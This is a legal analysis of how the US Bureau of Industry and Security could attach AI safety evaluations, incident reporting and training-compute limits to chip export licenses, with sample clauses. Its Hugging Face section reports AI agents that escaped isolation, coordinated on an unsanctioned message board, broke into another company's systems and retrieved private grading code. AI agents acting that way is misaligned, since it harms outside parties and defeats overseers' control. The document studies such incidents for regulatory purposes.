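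### Whether the operator's consent is enough

BIS could argue that an operator has little ground to complain about a duty it took on voluntarily. No company has to join the program, and an operator nominated by the US government may decline. An applicant that the committee refuses can still receive chips under ordinary licenses, and the refusal creates no new license requirement. The Malaysian operator therefore has more choice than a buyer who must accept a license condition or go without the chips. It would also have read and signed the terms.

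BIS gets its powers from Congress, and a company's consent can't enlarge them. For example, ECRA's ban on application fees, section 4815(c), would still apply if the operator offered BIS a million dollars to process its application. Similarly, the Supreme Court in *Nollan* struck down a condition on a building permit even though the beachfront owners could have avoided it by not rebuilding their house.

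That answer is right about the limits of BIS's power. The operator's signature doesn't make a duty lawful if the duty has no connection to the purposes of export control, as with a promise to test chatbots for bad medical advice. The same is true of a duty to test models that have never run on American chips.

Consent matters more where BIS already has a reasonable claim to the power to impose a condition. An operator that has agreed to the condition can't complain that it was a surprise, and BIS can point to the signed promise if the operator breaks it. Consent also helps with inspections, since US officials could not enter a data center in Malaysia without permission. But the operator's consent does not bind its cloud customers, and Malaysia's government would also have to accept the inspections.

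### Operators can choose ordinary licenses

The operator's freedom to forgo VEU status supports the consent argument, but it also limits what BIS can ask. If VEU status required the Malaysian operator to test its models and an ordinary license did not, the operator could ask its seller to apply for a license instead. A single order of 50,000 chips might need only one license, and the operator would avoid the customer reports, the public listing and the need to involve its government.

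The lack of listed data centers suggests that few operators found the program worth the effort. BIS expected only about ten applications when it opened the program. When the United States approved large sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, Commerce did not add either company to the published VEU list. This evidence is not conclusive, because for most of that period BIS had said it would not enforce the printed rules, which gave operators good reason to wait.

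BIS could make the program more attractive by offering validated end users faster delivery of new chip models or fewer limits on expansion. An operator building a site in stages would gain most, because every licensing delay leaves part of an expensive data center empty. BIS could then ask for moderate testing in return, and it could ask for more if ordinary licensing were slower and less certain.

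BIS could also put the same testing duty into both routes, with a presumption of denial like the one in its January 2026 rule for China. The testing would then give operators no reason to avoid the VEU program. But operators also couldn't get the chips without the testing, so BIS could no longer argue that they had freely chosen the duty.

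## Requiring safety evaluations and incident reports

Whether BIS uses a license or a VEU letter, it has to write each safety duty clearly enough for a company to follow and a court to enforce. A testing duty is easiest to defend as a limit on how the licensed chips are used. Nobody could use them to offer a powerful model to outsiders until someone had tested whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A reporting duty has a clearer legal basis, because Congress expressly let BIS obtain information from foreign companies. That power easily covers reports of missing chips, but it covers reports of a model's dangerous behavior only if BIS needs the information to run its export controls.

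### Who tests, and which models

The Malaysian operator may be unable to test the models in its own data center. If it rents its chips to a developer, the developer holds the model's weights and won't want the operator to examine them. The developer should run the tests, but the license may not name it and so may not bind it. The clause should therefore make the operator responsible for what it allows on its chips, and let it rely on a signed summary from whoever tested the model. An operator that trains its own models would test them itself or hire an evaluator.

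The clause should cover any large model offered to outside users on the licensed chips, wherever the developer trained it. It would then cover a developer that trains a model in Norway and serves it from licensed chips in Malaysia. Serving a model is a use of the chips, so this requirement is much easier to defend than a duty to test models that never run on them.

BIS needs a size threshold because ECRA allows controls only to the extent necessary. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which BIS proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024, would have required American developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The Malaysian operator's 50,000 H200s could reach that total in about 58 days if each chip ran at 40 percent of its peak speed of roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

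Some dangerous models are much smaller. Avellar and Grunewald warn that weapons work may not need exceptional computing power. A license clause can also use the threshold of 10^23 operations that BIS planned for a separate survey covering models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The same 50,000 chips would reach that threshold in under an hour and a half.

The testing protocol should specify which changes to a model require a new test, such as any that weaken its safeguards. Exempting every modified version would leave a large loophole, because a customer can remove the safeguards with a little extra training, but requiring a full test after each small change would stop ordinary business.

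### Which dangers

A drafter can check each proposed test by asking what BIS could lawfully do with a bad result. BIS has a reason to stop licensing chip exports to a company whose model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but not to one whose model gives biased hiring advice. It therefore has no good argument for requiring a test for hiring bias.

| What the test measures | Basis in section 4811 | Include it? |
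|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Weapons proliferation, (2)(A) | Yes |
| Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Disruption of critical infrastructure, (2)(A)(v) | Yes |
| Ability to copy itself onto other computers | Partly (2)(A)(v), because the model may have to break in | As part of the hacking test |
| Deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown | Foreign policy, (2)(D) | Only after the government declares a policy on loss of control |
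| Bias or bad medical advice | None | No |

In 2024 BIS also planned to ask American developers about self-replication, and its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. BIS could justify those questions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. BIS explained that defense companies would build AI models into their products, where an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents. That reason doesn't apply to a Malaysian operator with no part in supplying the US military.

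### Whose standard

A clause that only requires "adequate" testing would be nearly impossible to enforce, because the operator could call almost any test adequate. BIS should attach a protocol that specifies the tests, the conditions for running them and the result that counts as dangerous. It could write the protocol with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, or approve one that the operator proposes. The license should cite a dated version of the protocol, because an operator bound by future versions could object that its duties had changed without notice.

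BIS probably can't run the tests itself. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald expect that even that amount would leave it short of resources. They propose using private auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. Until one does, BIS could approve an evaluator in each license, on terms like those it set for chip laboratories in January 2026.

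The test materials may need protection too. Detailed questions about making a pathogen can contain technology that BIS controls, so an American evaluator might need a license to send them to Malaysia. The evaluator could avoid the license requirement by keeping the questions in the United States, scoring the answers there and sending back only the results.

### A sample evaluation clause

> The Recipient shall not use the licensed chips, or let a customer use them, to offer a covered model to outside users until the model's developer, or an evaluator that BIS accepts, has tested the model under the attached protocol and given the Recipient a signed summary of the results. A "covered model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences. The protocol states which later versions need a new test. The tests shall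 measure whether the model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether it can find and exploit software flaws in ways that could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a result exceeds a limit in the protocol, the Recipient shall notify BIS within five business days of learning of it, and shall not allow the model to be offered to outside users on the licensed chips until a repeat test falls below the limit. Separately from these requirements, the Recipient shall send BIS each summary within 30 days of receiving it.

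The weapons wording in paragraph 3 follows BIS's own 2024 definition, which makes it harder for a challenger to call the standard arbitrary. That definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards. The protocol should require tests with and without safeguards. Whether the operator may offer the model should depend on the results with safeguards, since they show what a customer could do with it. The results without safeguards show what a thief could do with stolen weights, and therefore how well the developer needs to guard them.

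Under paragraph 4, the operator violates the license only if it hides a bad result or offers the model anyway. If the operator automatically lost its chips after a bad result, it would have a strong reason to choose an evaluator that finds nothing. BIS can still suspend or revoke the license under section 4813(a)(5)(B) if the operator can't control the danger. The clause doesn't require anyone to delete the model, because a deletion requirement would regulate the developer's property instead of the use of the chips.

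The clause also doesn't cover internal use. A company could let its own staff use an untested model, and thieves could steal it before any test. Extending the clause to internal use would give more protection, but the protocol would have to allow at least the use needed for testing.

### Testing and handing over results

Paragraph 5 is separate from the rest because a duty to hand over results has a different legal basis from a duty to produce them. BIS can demand existing results under its power to obtain information in section 4813(a)(8). A duty to test has to rest on its power under section 4813(a)(5)(A) to attach conditions. BIS could argue that a test is only a way of obtaining information, and a court might accept that for a simple task such as counting chips. That reading is strained for an experiment that takes weeks, requires specialists and delays a product. If a court struck down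 the testing duty, the separate wording would give BIS a good argument for keeping the duty to hand over results.

In its 2024 proposal for American developers, BIS sought the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. BIS did not propose requiring developers to conduct such tests, so a drafter can cite the proposal as a model for paragraph 5 but not for paragraph 1.

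If operators must share test results but are not required to test, a company that never looks for dangers has nothing to report. BIS can reduce this problem by asking the operator to state, for each covered model, whether anyone has tested it and for what. BIS could then take a lack of testing into account when the operator next applies for chips. An American developer might object that such questions compel it to speak, but a foreign company abroad could hardly rely on the First Amendment.

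### What BIS may ask about incidents

Section 4813(a)(8) of the U.S. Code directs the Secretary of Commerce to obtain from both Americans and foreigners any information "necessary" to carry out ECRA's export control provisions. This power doesn't depend on a license, so BIS could require reports about controlled chips in Japan, where most buyers need no license, or in American-owned data centers in Malaysia. Reporting can therefore fill part of the gap left by the license exemptions, though BIS could not impose a testing duty in those places in the same way.

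The word "necessary" limits which reports BIS can require. Courts usually give agencies room to investigate. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may demand information just to check that a company is obeying the law, if the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. But "necessary" is stricter than "relevant", so the safest course is for BIS to tie each required report to a decision it has to make under ECRA, such as whether to ship the rest of an order, renew an authorization or put a company on the Entity List.

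Reports on the chips themselves easily meet this test. If 2,000 of the Malaysian operator's H200s disappear, BIS has to know before it approves more. BIS already requires comparable reports from chip factories, which must send it quarterly information on certain chip designers they supply, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Under the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, foreign buyers who used the exception for small orders also had to send BIS a certification and notify it when they reached their yearly limit, according to JD Supra.

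The operator can report missing chips only if it knows which chips it should have. The EAR's general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs, though BIS requires them from validated data centers. A license should also require these logs, with serial numbers, but they may not be enough. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors. Inventory checks should therefore include switching on some of the servers.

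How much a report on a model's behavior matters to BIS depends on what the model did. If a model running on the licensed chips helps someone make a nerve agent, BIS has to decide whether the operator should keep those chips, but it has no such decision to make if the model lies to a customer about a refund. A model that breaks into a computer system falls between these cases. It may have damaged nothing important, but it has shown an ability that a hostile user could use against a power grid, and BIS would want to know how the operator lost control of it.

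### A sample incident clause

> 1. The Recipient shall notify BIS within 72 hours of learning that licensed chips are missing or have left the approved site, or that a person or a model has used them without authorization.
>
> 2. The Recipient shall notify BIS within 72 hours of learning that a model running on the licensed chips has, whether or not anyone intended it:
> (a) given substantial help to a person trying to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
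> (b) entered a non-public part of another party's computer system, or disrupted that system, without that party's permission.
>
> 3. The notice shall describe what happened, which chips and model were involved, and what the Recipient has done to stop it. It shall not include model weights, or personal data beyond what BIS needs to understand the event. The Recipient shall submit a full report within 30 days.
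>
> 4. The Recipient shall require each customer that runs covered models on the licensed chips to notify the Recipient of any event in paragraph 2 within 24 hours, and shall stop serving a customer that deliberately fails to do so.

BIS can defend paragraph 1 even if a court rejects paragraph 2, so the license should state that each applies independently of the other. In paragraph 2(b), "non-public" excludes trivial cases, such as a model that ignores a website's request not to copy its pages. The reference to permission excludes security firms hired to attack their clients' systems. Paragraph 4 is necessary because the operator may see only that its chips are busy, while the customer knows what its model has done.

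### Would the Hugging Face break-in have been reportable?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

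Suppose OpenAI had been renting the Malaysian operator's licensed chips to run those agents. The break-in would have been reportable under paragraph 2(b), even though OpenAI had not intended it, because the agents entered another company's systems without permission. OpenAI would have had 24 hours to tell the operator, which would then have had 72 hours to tell BIS.

Other plausible wordings would not have covered the incident. A duty to report disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a hospital, probably would not cover Hugging Face. If the duty covered only "malicious" activity, OpenAI could argue that nobody had acted maliciously.

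Paragraph 1 might have applied too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that five agents had also run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code. If those computers had contained licensed chips, a model would have used them without authorization. BIS would have its strongest legal basis for demanding that report, because it concerns the chips.

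The clause has gaps. It would not have required a report about the message board, the earliest sign of trouble. BIS could add a duty to report agents that escape the limits set for them, but that duty would mainly address loss of control and would need the declared foreign policy that the government has not yet adopted. The clause also would not apply if OpenAI had only trained the agents in Malaysia and run them elsewhere. If OpenAI had owned the Malaysian data center, its chips would probably have arrived under the exemption for American companies, without a license that could contain the clause. BIS would then need a separate reporting rule under section 4813(a)(8).

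The break-in also matters for the evaluation clause because it happened during the kind of test the clause requires. Testing a model's hacking ability means letting it try to hack, so the protocol should require the evaluator to cut the test systems off from the internet and check that they are isolated before starting.

### Confidentiality

An operator will report more openly if its competitors can't read the reports. Under 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), BIS must withhold from the public information obtained through license applications and ECRA reporting requirements, even if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Secretary can release the information after finding that release is in the national interest, and congressional committees can obtain it. The EAR's confidentiality rule, section 748.1(c), covers only information about license applications and still cites the repealed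 1979 Act. The clause should therefore cite section 4820(h), which plainly covers an incident report filed two years after BIS issued the license.

Secrecy can also reduce safety. If the Malaysian operator reported a break-in that the victim had not noticed, BIS might hesitate to warn the victim without a national interest finding. The license should include the operator's advance consent to such warnings and to sharing reports with the US agencies that handle cyberattacks and weapons threats.

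### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires an agency to get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Approved questions carry an OMB control number, and nobody can be penalized for ignoring questions that lack one. Approval generally takes months, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in discussing data collection on data centers. ECRA's exemption from the usual rulemaking procedure doesn't remove the need for OMB approval.

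A reporting duty in one operator's license would normally stay below the limit of ten. A general rule counts as reaching ten or more however few companies it affects, so BIS would need approval for a reporting rule covering all large data centers. It could try to use an approval it already has. In 2024 it planned to collect the developers' reports under its existing approval for surveys of defense-related industries. It estimated that the reports would add 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which was the most BIS thought did.

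A drafter should settle this before the rule takes effect. Otherwise an operator that concealed a serious break-in could escape a penalty because BIS had not obtained an OMB control number.

### Conflicts with foreign law

An incident report may contain information that the operator's country forbids it to send abroad. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act restricts transfers of personal data, and its Official Secrets Act could apply if the operator hosts government work. A Chinese buyer of H200s would face a harder problem, because China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and BIS is partly a law enforcement body.

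BIS can avoid many conflicts by asking for less information. A first notice rarely needs to include a user's name, and paragraph 3 of the sample clause leaves out most personal data. The operator can also include permission to report in its customer contracts, though a contract can't override a secrecy law.

For the conflicts that remain, the clause should require the operator to identify the local law, send everything it permits, and ask its government for permission to send the rest. BIS could pause further shipments in the meantime. If the clause simply excused the operator "where local law forbids" a report, a host government could cancel the duty by passing a secrecy law. An agreement with Malaysia on sharing the reports would solve most of the problem.

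### Why BIS used other statutes in 2024

BIS proposed two AI reporting systems in 2024 and based neither on ECRA. A challenger would cite this as evidence that BIS did not think ECRA authorized such requirements.

The September proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Each quarter, they would have told BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. They would also have reported computing clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The Malaysian order would fall just short of that threshold even at 8-bit precision, at about 9.9 × 10^19. BIS would then have sent questions about training, security, ownership of model weights and test results, and the company would have had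 30 days to answer.

BIS surveyed developers once, in January 2024, but never made the quarterly reports mandatory. The policy database AGORA (2024) still listed the proposal to require them as unfinished that November. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that directed Commerce to collect the reports.

The other proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have reported to their US supplier, which would have passed the reports to BIS and cut off any reseller that refused. Paragraph 4 of the sample incident clause uses a similar arrangement.

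BIS based the cloud proposal on the emergency powers that the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) had invoked against foreign hackers. It has apparently not issued a final rule, as a tracker of Federal Register documents listed none in February 2026. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the directive for the AI reports but left the 2021 order on customer identification in place.

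The developer proposal is weak evidence about the limits of ECRA, because BIS did not choose the statute. Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to use the Defense Production Act. That Act also suited the proposal, since the reports came from American companies that might not be exporting anything. It lets the President require information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and it expressly covers studies of American industry. ECRA's standard, "necessary", is narrower, and BIS would have struggled to explain why controlling exports required a quarterly report on a model trained in Texas for American users.

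The cloud proposal is better evidence of a gap in ECRA, but the gap concerns services. When a foreign customer rents a server in Virginia, no chip leaves the country, so there is no export license for BIS to attach a reporting duty to. The Malaysian operator, by contrast, receives chips and needs a license for them. In November 2026 BIS relied on ECRA to control remote computing in foreign data centers by regulating the chips inside them.

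The two proposals also bind different parties than a license condition would. BIS would have imposed duties directly on American companies, and on foreign resellers only through their American suppliers. ECRA's text refers to both "conditions" and "information" from "foreign persons." BIS therefore probably chose other statutes in 2024 because it needed them to reach domestic companies and cloud services, not because it doubted its power over foreign buyers of chips.

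A challenger can make a better argument from what BIS did under ECRA. In October 2024, three weeks after proposing the developer reports, BIS opened the VEU program to foreign data centers. It had just drafted detailed questions about safety tests, but it did not add them to the reports it required from these operators every six months, despite its warning about AI and weapons. It also did not require safety tests when it restricted model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule three months later.

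BIS can fairly answer that it was trying to attract operators to a new program and that an agency doesn't give up a power by not using it. But the first operator to receive a testing clause could still truthfully tell a court that BIS had a good opportunity to claim this power in 2024 and did not.

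## Limiting training runs

Of the three AI safety conditions, a limit on training runs has the closest connection to the exported item because it restricts the use of the chips themselves, like the familiar ban on using exported computers to design missiles. A safety test instead examines a model made with the chips. The limit is also the most intrusive condition, because it can stop the Malaysian operator from building a product at all, even a harmless one. Reporting takes some staff time, and testing may delay a product.

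BIS already restricts how much computing power some companies may rent, under section 744.24 of the EAR, which it added in November 2026. That section is a good precedent for limiting computing power by amount and by customer. But its restrictions do not depend on how dangerous a model might be, so BIS would need a separate justification for capping civilian training in a friendly country.

### Section 744.24

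Under Section 744.24, a party needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center, anywhere abroad, that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies. Those companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers chips under ECCN 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), computers under 4A090, the related .z items, and the associated software and technology.

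Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness that it is highly probable. Avellar and Grunewald explain that warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and that exporters cannot "self-blind" by avoiding the answers. BIS also expects data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

A large amount means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data center or across "linked data centers". Data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering "companies". An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each using 400 H200s, should assume that BIS will count all 800 chips together, which would put the operator over the threshold.

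An operator that relies on the exemption for commercial recommender systems has to know what kind of program its customer is running.

The control also covers changes of use after delivery. If the Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it would then need a license, even if it had bought the chips secondhand and played no part in the original export. BIS can require this because such a change counts as an in-country transfer under ECRA. A drafter could apply the same reasoning to a training limit by defining a run above the limit as a new end use that needs its own permission.

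The control applies even to foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts, which the de minimis rule normally exempts from US control. Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. A separate 30-day grace period covers some shipments already in transit. BIS reviews license applications case by case, so it can approve one with conditions.

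### The dispute over earlier deployments

In the November rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of data centers that had previously served these customers, but the operators have a strong argument against those claims. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing power through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that before November 2026 export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips would have needed a license.

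BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" because exporting chips "for" companies from these countries already required a license. Read broadly, "for" could cover chips that a Malaysian operator bought to rent to a Chinese company. But an operator that relied on BIS's own opinions could reasonably say it had no warning of that reading.

The old opinions still matter for a training limit because Wiley finds that the November rule narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. So a drafter should limit the use of the licensed chips, which are clearly subject to the EAR, and avoid language that regulates the sale of cloud services.

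### Amount, customer and danger

Section 744.24 is strong evidence that BIS believes it can regulate computing power by quantity and by user. BIS says the control is meant to make it harder for companies from these countries to use American chips to "train advanced SI models". No court appears to have reviewed the control.

However, the license requirement depends on who the customer is. The operator would need a license if a Chinese company rented 1,000 H200s to train a harmless weather model, but section 744.24 would not apply if a Malaysian company used all 50,000 to train a model that could design pathogens. BIS also counts computing power whether the customer trains models with it or only runs them, and it sets no limit on the size of a single training run.

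BIS has used the size of a training run as a threshold before. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained on more than 10^26 operations, because BIS considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The rule also contained something close to a training limit. According to Perkins Coie, a company that wanted chips under the exception for close allies had to certify that it would not let companies from outside the United States and 18 favored countries and territories rent enough of its computing power to train such a model. This requirement, too, depended on the customer's nationality.

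### How much training 12 million TPP allows

The two thresholds measure different things. TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, while 10^26 is a total number of calculations. A simple formula connects them:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, is again assumed to be 40 percent. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same peak speed and the same TPP, about 15,800. At 40 percent utilization, each chip performs 3.96 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second.

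The threshold in section 744.24 is equivalent to about 760 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Together they perform about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second, so they would need about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,500 chips, or 43 times the threshold.

The table gives the time for three sizes of training run, including one of 10^23 operations, the threshold BIS planned to use for biological models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

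| Chips | 10^23 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 (the section 744.24 threshold) | 3.8 days | 385 days | 10.5 years |
| 32,500 | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 90 days |
| 50,000 (the Malaysian order) | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |

In 8-bit arithmetic the chips can run twice as fast, which would halve these times.

A limit of 760 chips would therefore leave a customer far from able to train the largest general-purpose models, but the customer could still train a large biological model in less than a week, so no single limit works for both dangers.

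### Chips, operations or customers

A limit on chips is the easiest to check, because inspectors can count them. But it only slows training, so a customer can still complete a large run by taking longer. The drafter should also state the limit in total processing performance (TPP), since 760 chips of a newer type may provide as much computing power as several thousand H100s.

A limit on operations fits the theory that larger runs produce more dangerous models, but it requires records of every large run. A limit by customer has the best precedent and is simple to apply when the operator signs a contract, but it does little for safety because a friendly company can train a dangerous model by accident or have one stolen.

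An AI safety condition should therefore limit the number of operations in a training run and use the number of chips only to exempt small customers. Even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 760 H200s would need about two years to reach 10^26 operations. The operator can exempt customers of that size unless they train biological models, which keeps the burden closer to what is necessary.

### Caps, waiting periods and checkpoints

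BIS could forbid training runs above a fixed size. An outright cap is easy to understand and requires no judgment about a model's abilities, but it blocks safe models, and no test result can lift it. Lawmakers have mostly used computing thresholds to trigger duties rather than bans. Under the EU's AI Act, passing 10^25 operations leads to extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI attached only reporting duties to its thresholds.

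A notice-and-wait duty would require the operator to tell BIS about a large run and then wait, for example 30 days, before starting it. BIS has used advance notice for chips before. Under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, exporters notify BIS before sending certain chips to China and other restricted destinations, so that the government can assess the risk. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required the most trusted data center companies to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. Both concern deliveries, but their procedure is a useful model for training runs.

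A waiting period has a weakness, which is that BIS can't test a model that doesn't exist yet and would have to decide from the developer's plans, security and past models. If BIS could extend the wait indefinitely, the waiting period would become a cap on training without a stated standard. The license should therefore let the run begin after 30 days unless BIS gives a specific reason to stop it.

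A cap lifted after evaluation solves part of this problem. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an evaluator can test the model when the run reaches the limit. If the model can't help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, training continues. This option has the best legal basis of the three, because the pause depends on a danger that ECRA covers. It also protects against theft and internal misuse, unlike a test just before release.

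During a pause, the Malaysian operator's 50,000 chips could do other work, but the developer would lose time against its competitors. To reduce this delay, BIS could let training continue for another 2 × 10^25 operations while the evaluator works. That would give the evaluator about 12 days if the run used every chip.

### A sample training clause

> 1. A model's "training total" is the number of operations used to train it and any earlier version it was made from, on any hardware at any site. It includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each operation counts as one, whatever its bit length.
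>
> 2. A model reaches the limit when its training total passes 10^26. A model built on published weights reaches it only if the later training also exceeds the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the training total.
>
> 3. The Recipient shall notify BIS at least 30 days before it or a customer uses the licensed chips to take a model to the limit.
>
> 4. When a model reaches the limit, neither the Recipient nor a customer shall train it further on the licensed chips until it has passed the weapons and cyberattack tests in the attached protocol. During the tests, training may continue for up to 2 × 10^25 operations. Training meant to reduce a danger the tests found is also permitted.
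>
> 5. The Recipient shall record the chip-hours that each customer uses. If a customer uses more than 7 million in any twelve months, the Recipient shall obtain a signed statement from the customer giving the training total of its largest model.

BIS should again state that each paragraph applies independently, because its power to obtain information can support paragraph 3 but not paragraph 4. The last sentence of paragraph 4 is there because a developer often has to train a model further to make it refuse dangerous requests.

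### Ways around a limit

If a clause limits each "training run", a developer can stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, save the model and continue training it in what it calls a new run. Paragraph 1 prevents this by counting all the operations that went into the model. It also prevents a developer from counting only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Suppose pretraining took 9 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, took another 4 × 10^25. A clause limited to pretraining would cover only the first 9 × 10^25 of the total 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

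Counting everything creates a different problem for small companies. If a Malaysian startup adapted a published model that someone else had trained on 2 × 10^26 operations, its first hour of work would put it over the limit. Paragraph 2 avoids this with a test that, according to Perkins Coie, BIS used for unpublished models in the AI Diffusion Rule. Under that test, the startup would reach the limit only after adding about 6.7 × 10^25 operations of its own, or 25 percent of the new total.

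Splitting a run between sites is harder to prevent. A Chinese company that wanted to avoid section 744.24 could rent just under 760 chips at each of 43 data centers and use them all to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 90 days. The data centers might count as linked because they would be sharing one workload. But if they had different owners and used ordinary internet connections, the owners could argue that they weren't operating as "a unified whole", and they might not even know about each other.

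Paragraph 1 counts operations at every site, but the Malaysian operator can see only those at its own. Only the developer knows the total, so paragraph 5 requires large customers to sign a statement. A false statement would give the operator a reason to stop serving the customer.

The sample clause has one large gap, which is distillation. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one and so obtain much of the larger model's ability with far fewer operations. Adding the larger model's training to the total would close this gap, but it would also catch a shop that used a few thousand chatbot answers to train its customer service program. The safety tests are a better way to deal with distillation because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how it learned.

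### Measuring compliance

The operator can estimate an upper limit on a customer's training from the chip-hours it bills (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). At full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an H200 performs about 7.1 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a customer using H200s needs at least 14 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the same run takes about 70 million chip-hours.

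Paragraph 5 uses 7 million chip-hours, half of the theoretical minimum, so that a customer can't avoid it by splitting a run equally between two providers. At the more realistic speed, the customer would have to use more than ten providers. The figure equals about 800 chips running all year, close to BIS's threshold of 760. This method should raise fewer objections about trade secrets because the operator doesn't need to see a customer's code or data.

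Ansari rates monitoring through billing records as ready for use now, but notes that the records cover only one provider at a time. Other methods have larger weaknesses:

- **Workload classification.** Software that looks at power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.
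- **Power monitoring.** Meters can reveal that a site is working hard, but cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.
- **Counters on the chip.** The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and did not protect them against tampering. One estimate that Ansari cites is that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

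A license written in 2026 therefore can't depend on secure meters. Like the 1996 supercomputer safeguards, it can combine usage records with audits, and add inspections to confirm that the operator hasn't hidden any chips.

The self-reported number of operations will still be the weak point. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States, and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to verify developers' figures. BIS should allow for honest error, for example by treating an estimate within 10 percent of the true figure as compliant if the developer kept proper records.

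### Is a cap necessary?

A company could object that a cap on civilian training in Malaysia goes beyond what is "necessary" under ECRA. BIS requires licenses for Malaysia because of diversion, which a training cap would not prevent. In its press release, BIS presented section 744.24 as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. A Malaysian company that trains a model for Malaysian customers is not evading those restrictions.

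The exemption for American companies strengthens the objection, because BIS would have to explain why a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is too dangerous for the Malaysian operator but acceptable for an American company nearby. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

BIS could answer that the size of a training run is a reasonable warning sign, as it said in the AI Diffusion Rule. That justifies a closer look at large runs but hardly a ban on them, because many large models are not dangerous, small biological models can be, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

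A fixed limit also becomes outdated. According to Perkins Coie, 10^26 operations was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models in January 2025. Ansari cites research showing that training computation doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest models would reach about 8 × 10^26 by January 2027, so a cap of 10^26 would stop the Malaysian operator from training models weaker than those others already offer. BIS recognized a similar problem in the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted unpublished models trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best published ones. A training limit should rise in the same way, and BIS should publish the current figure.

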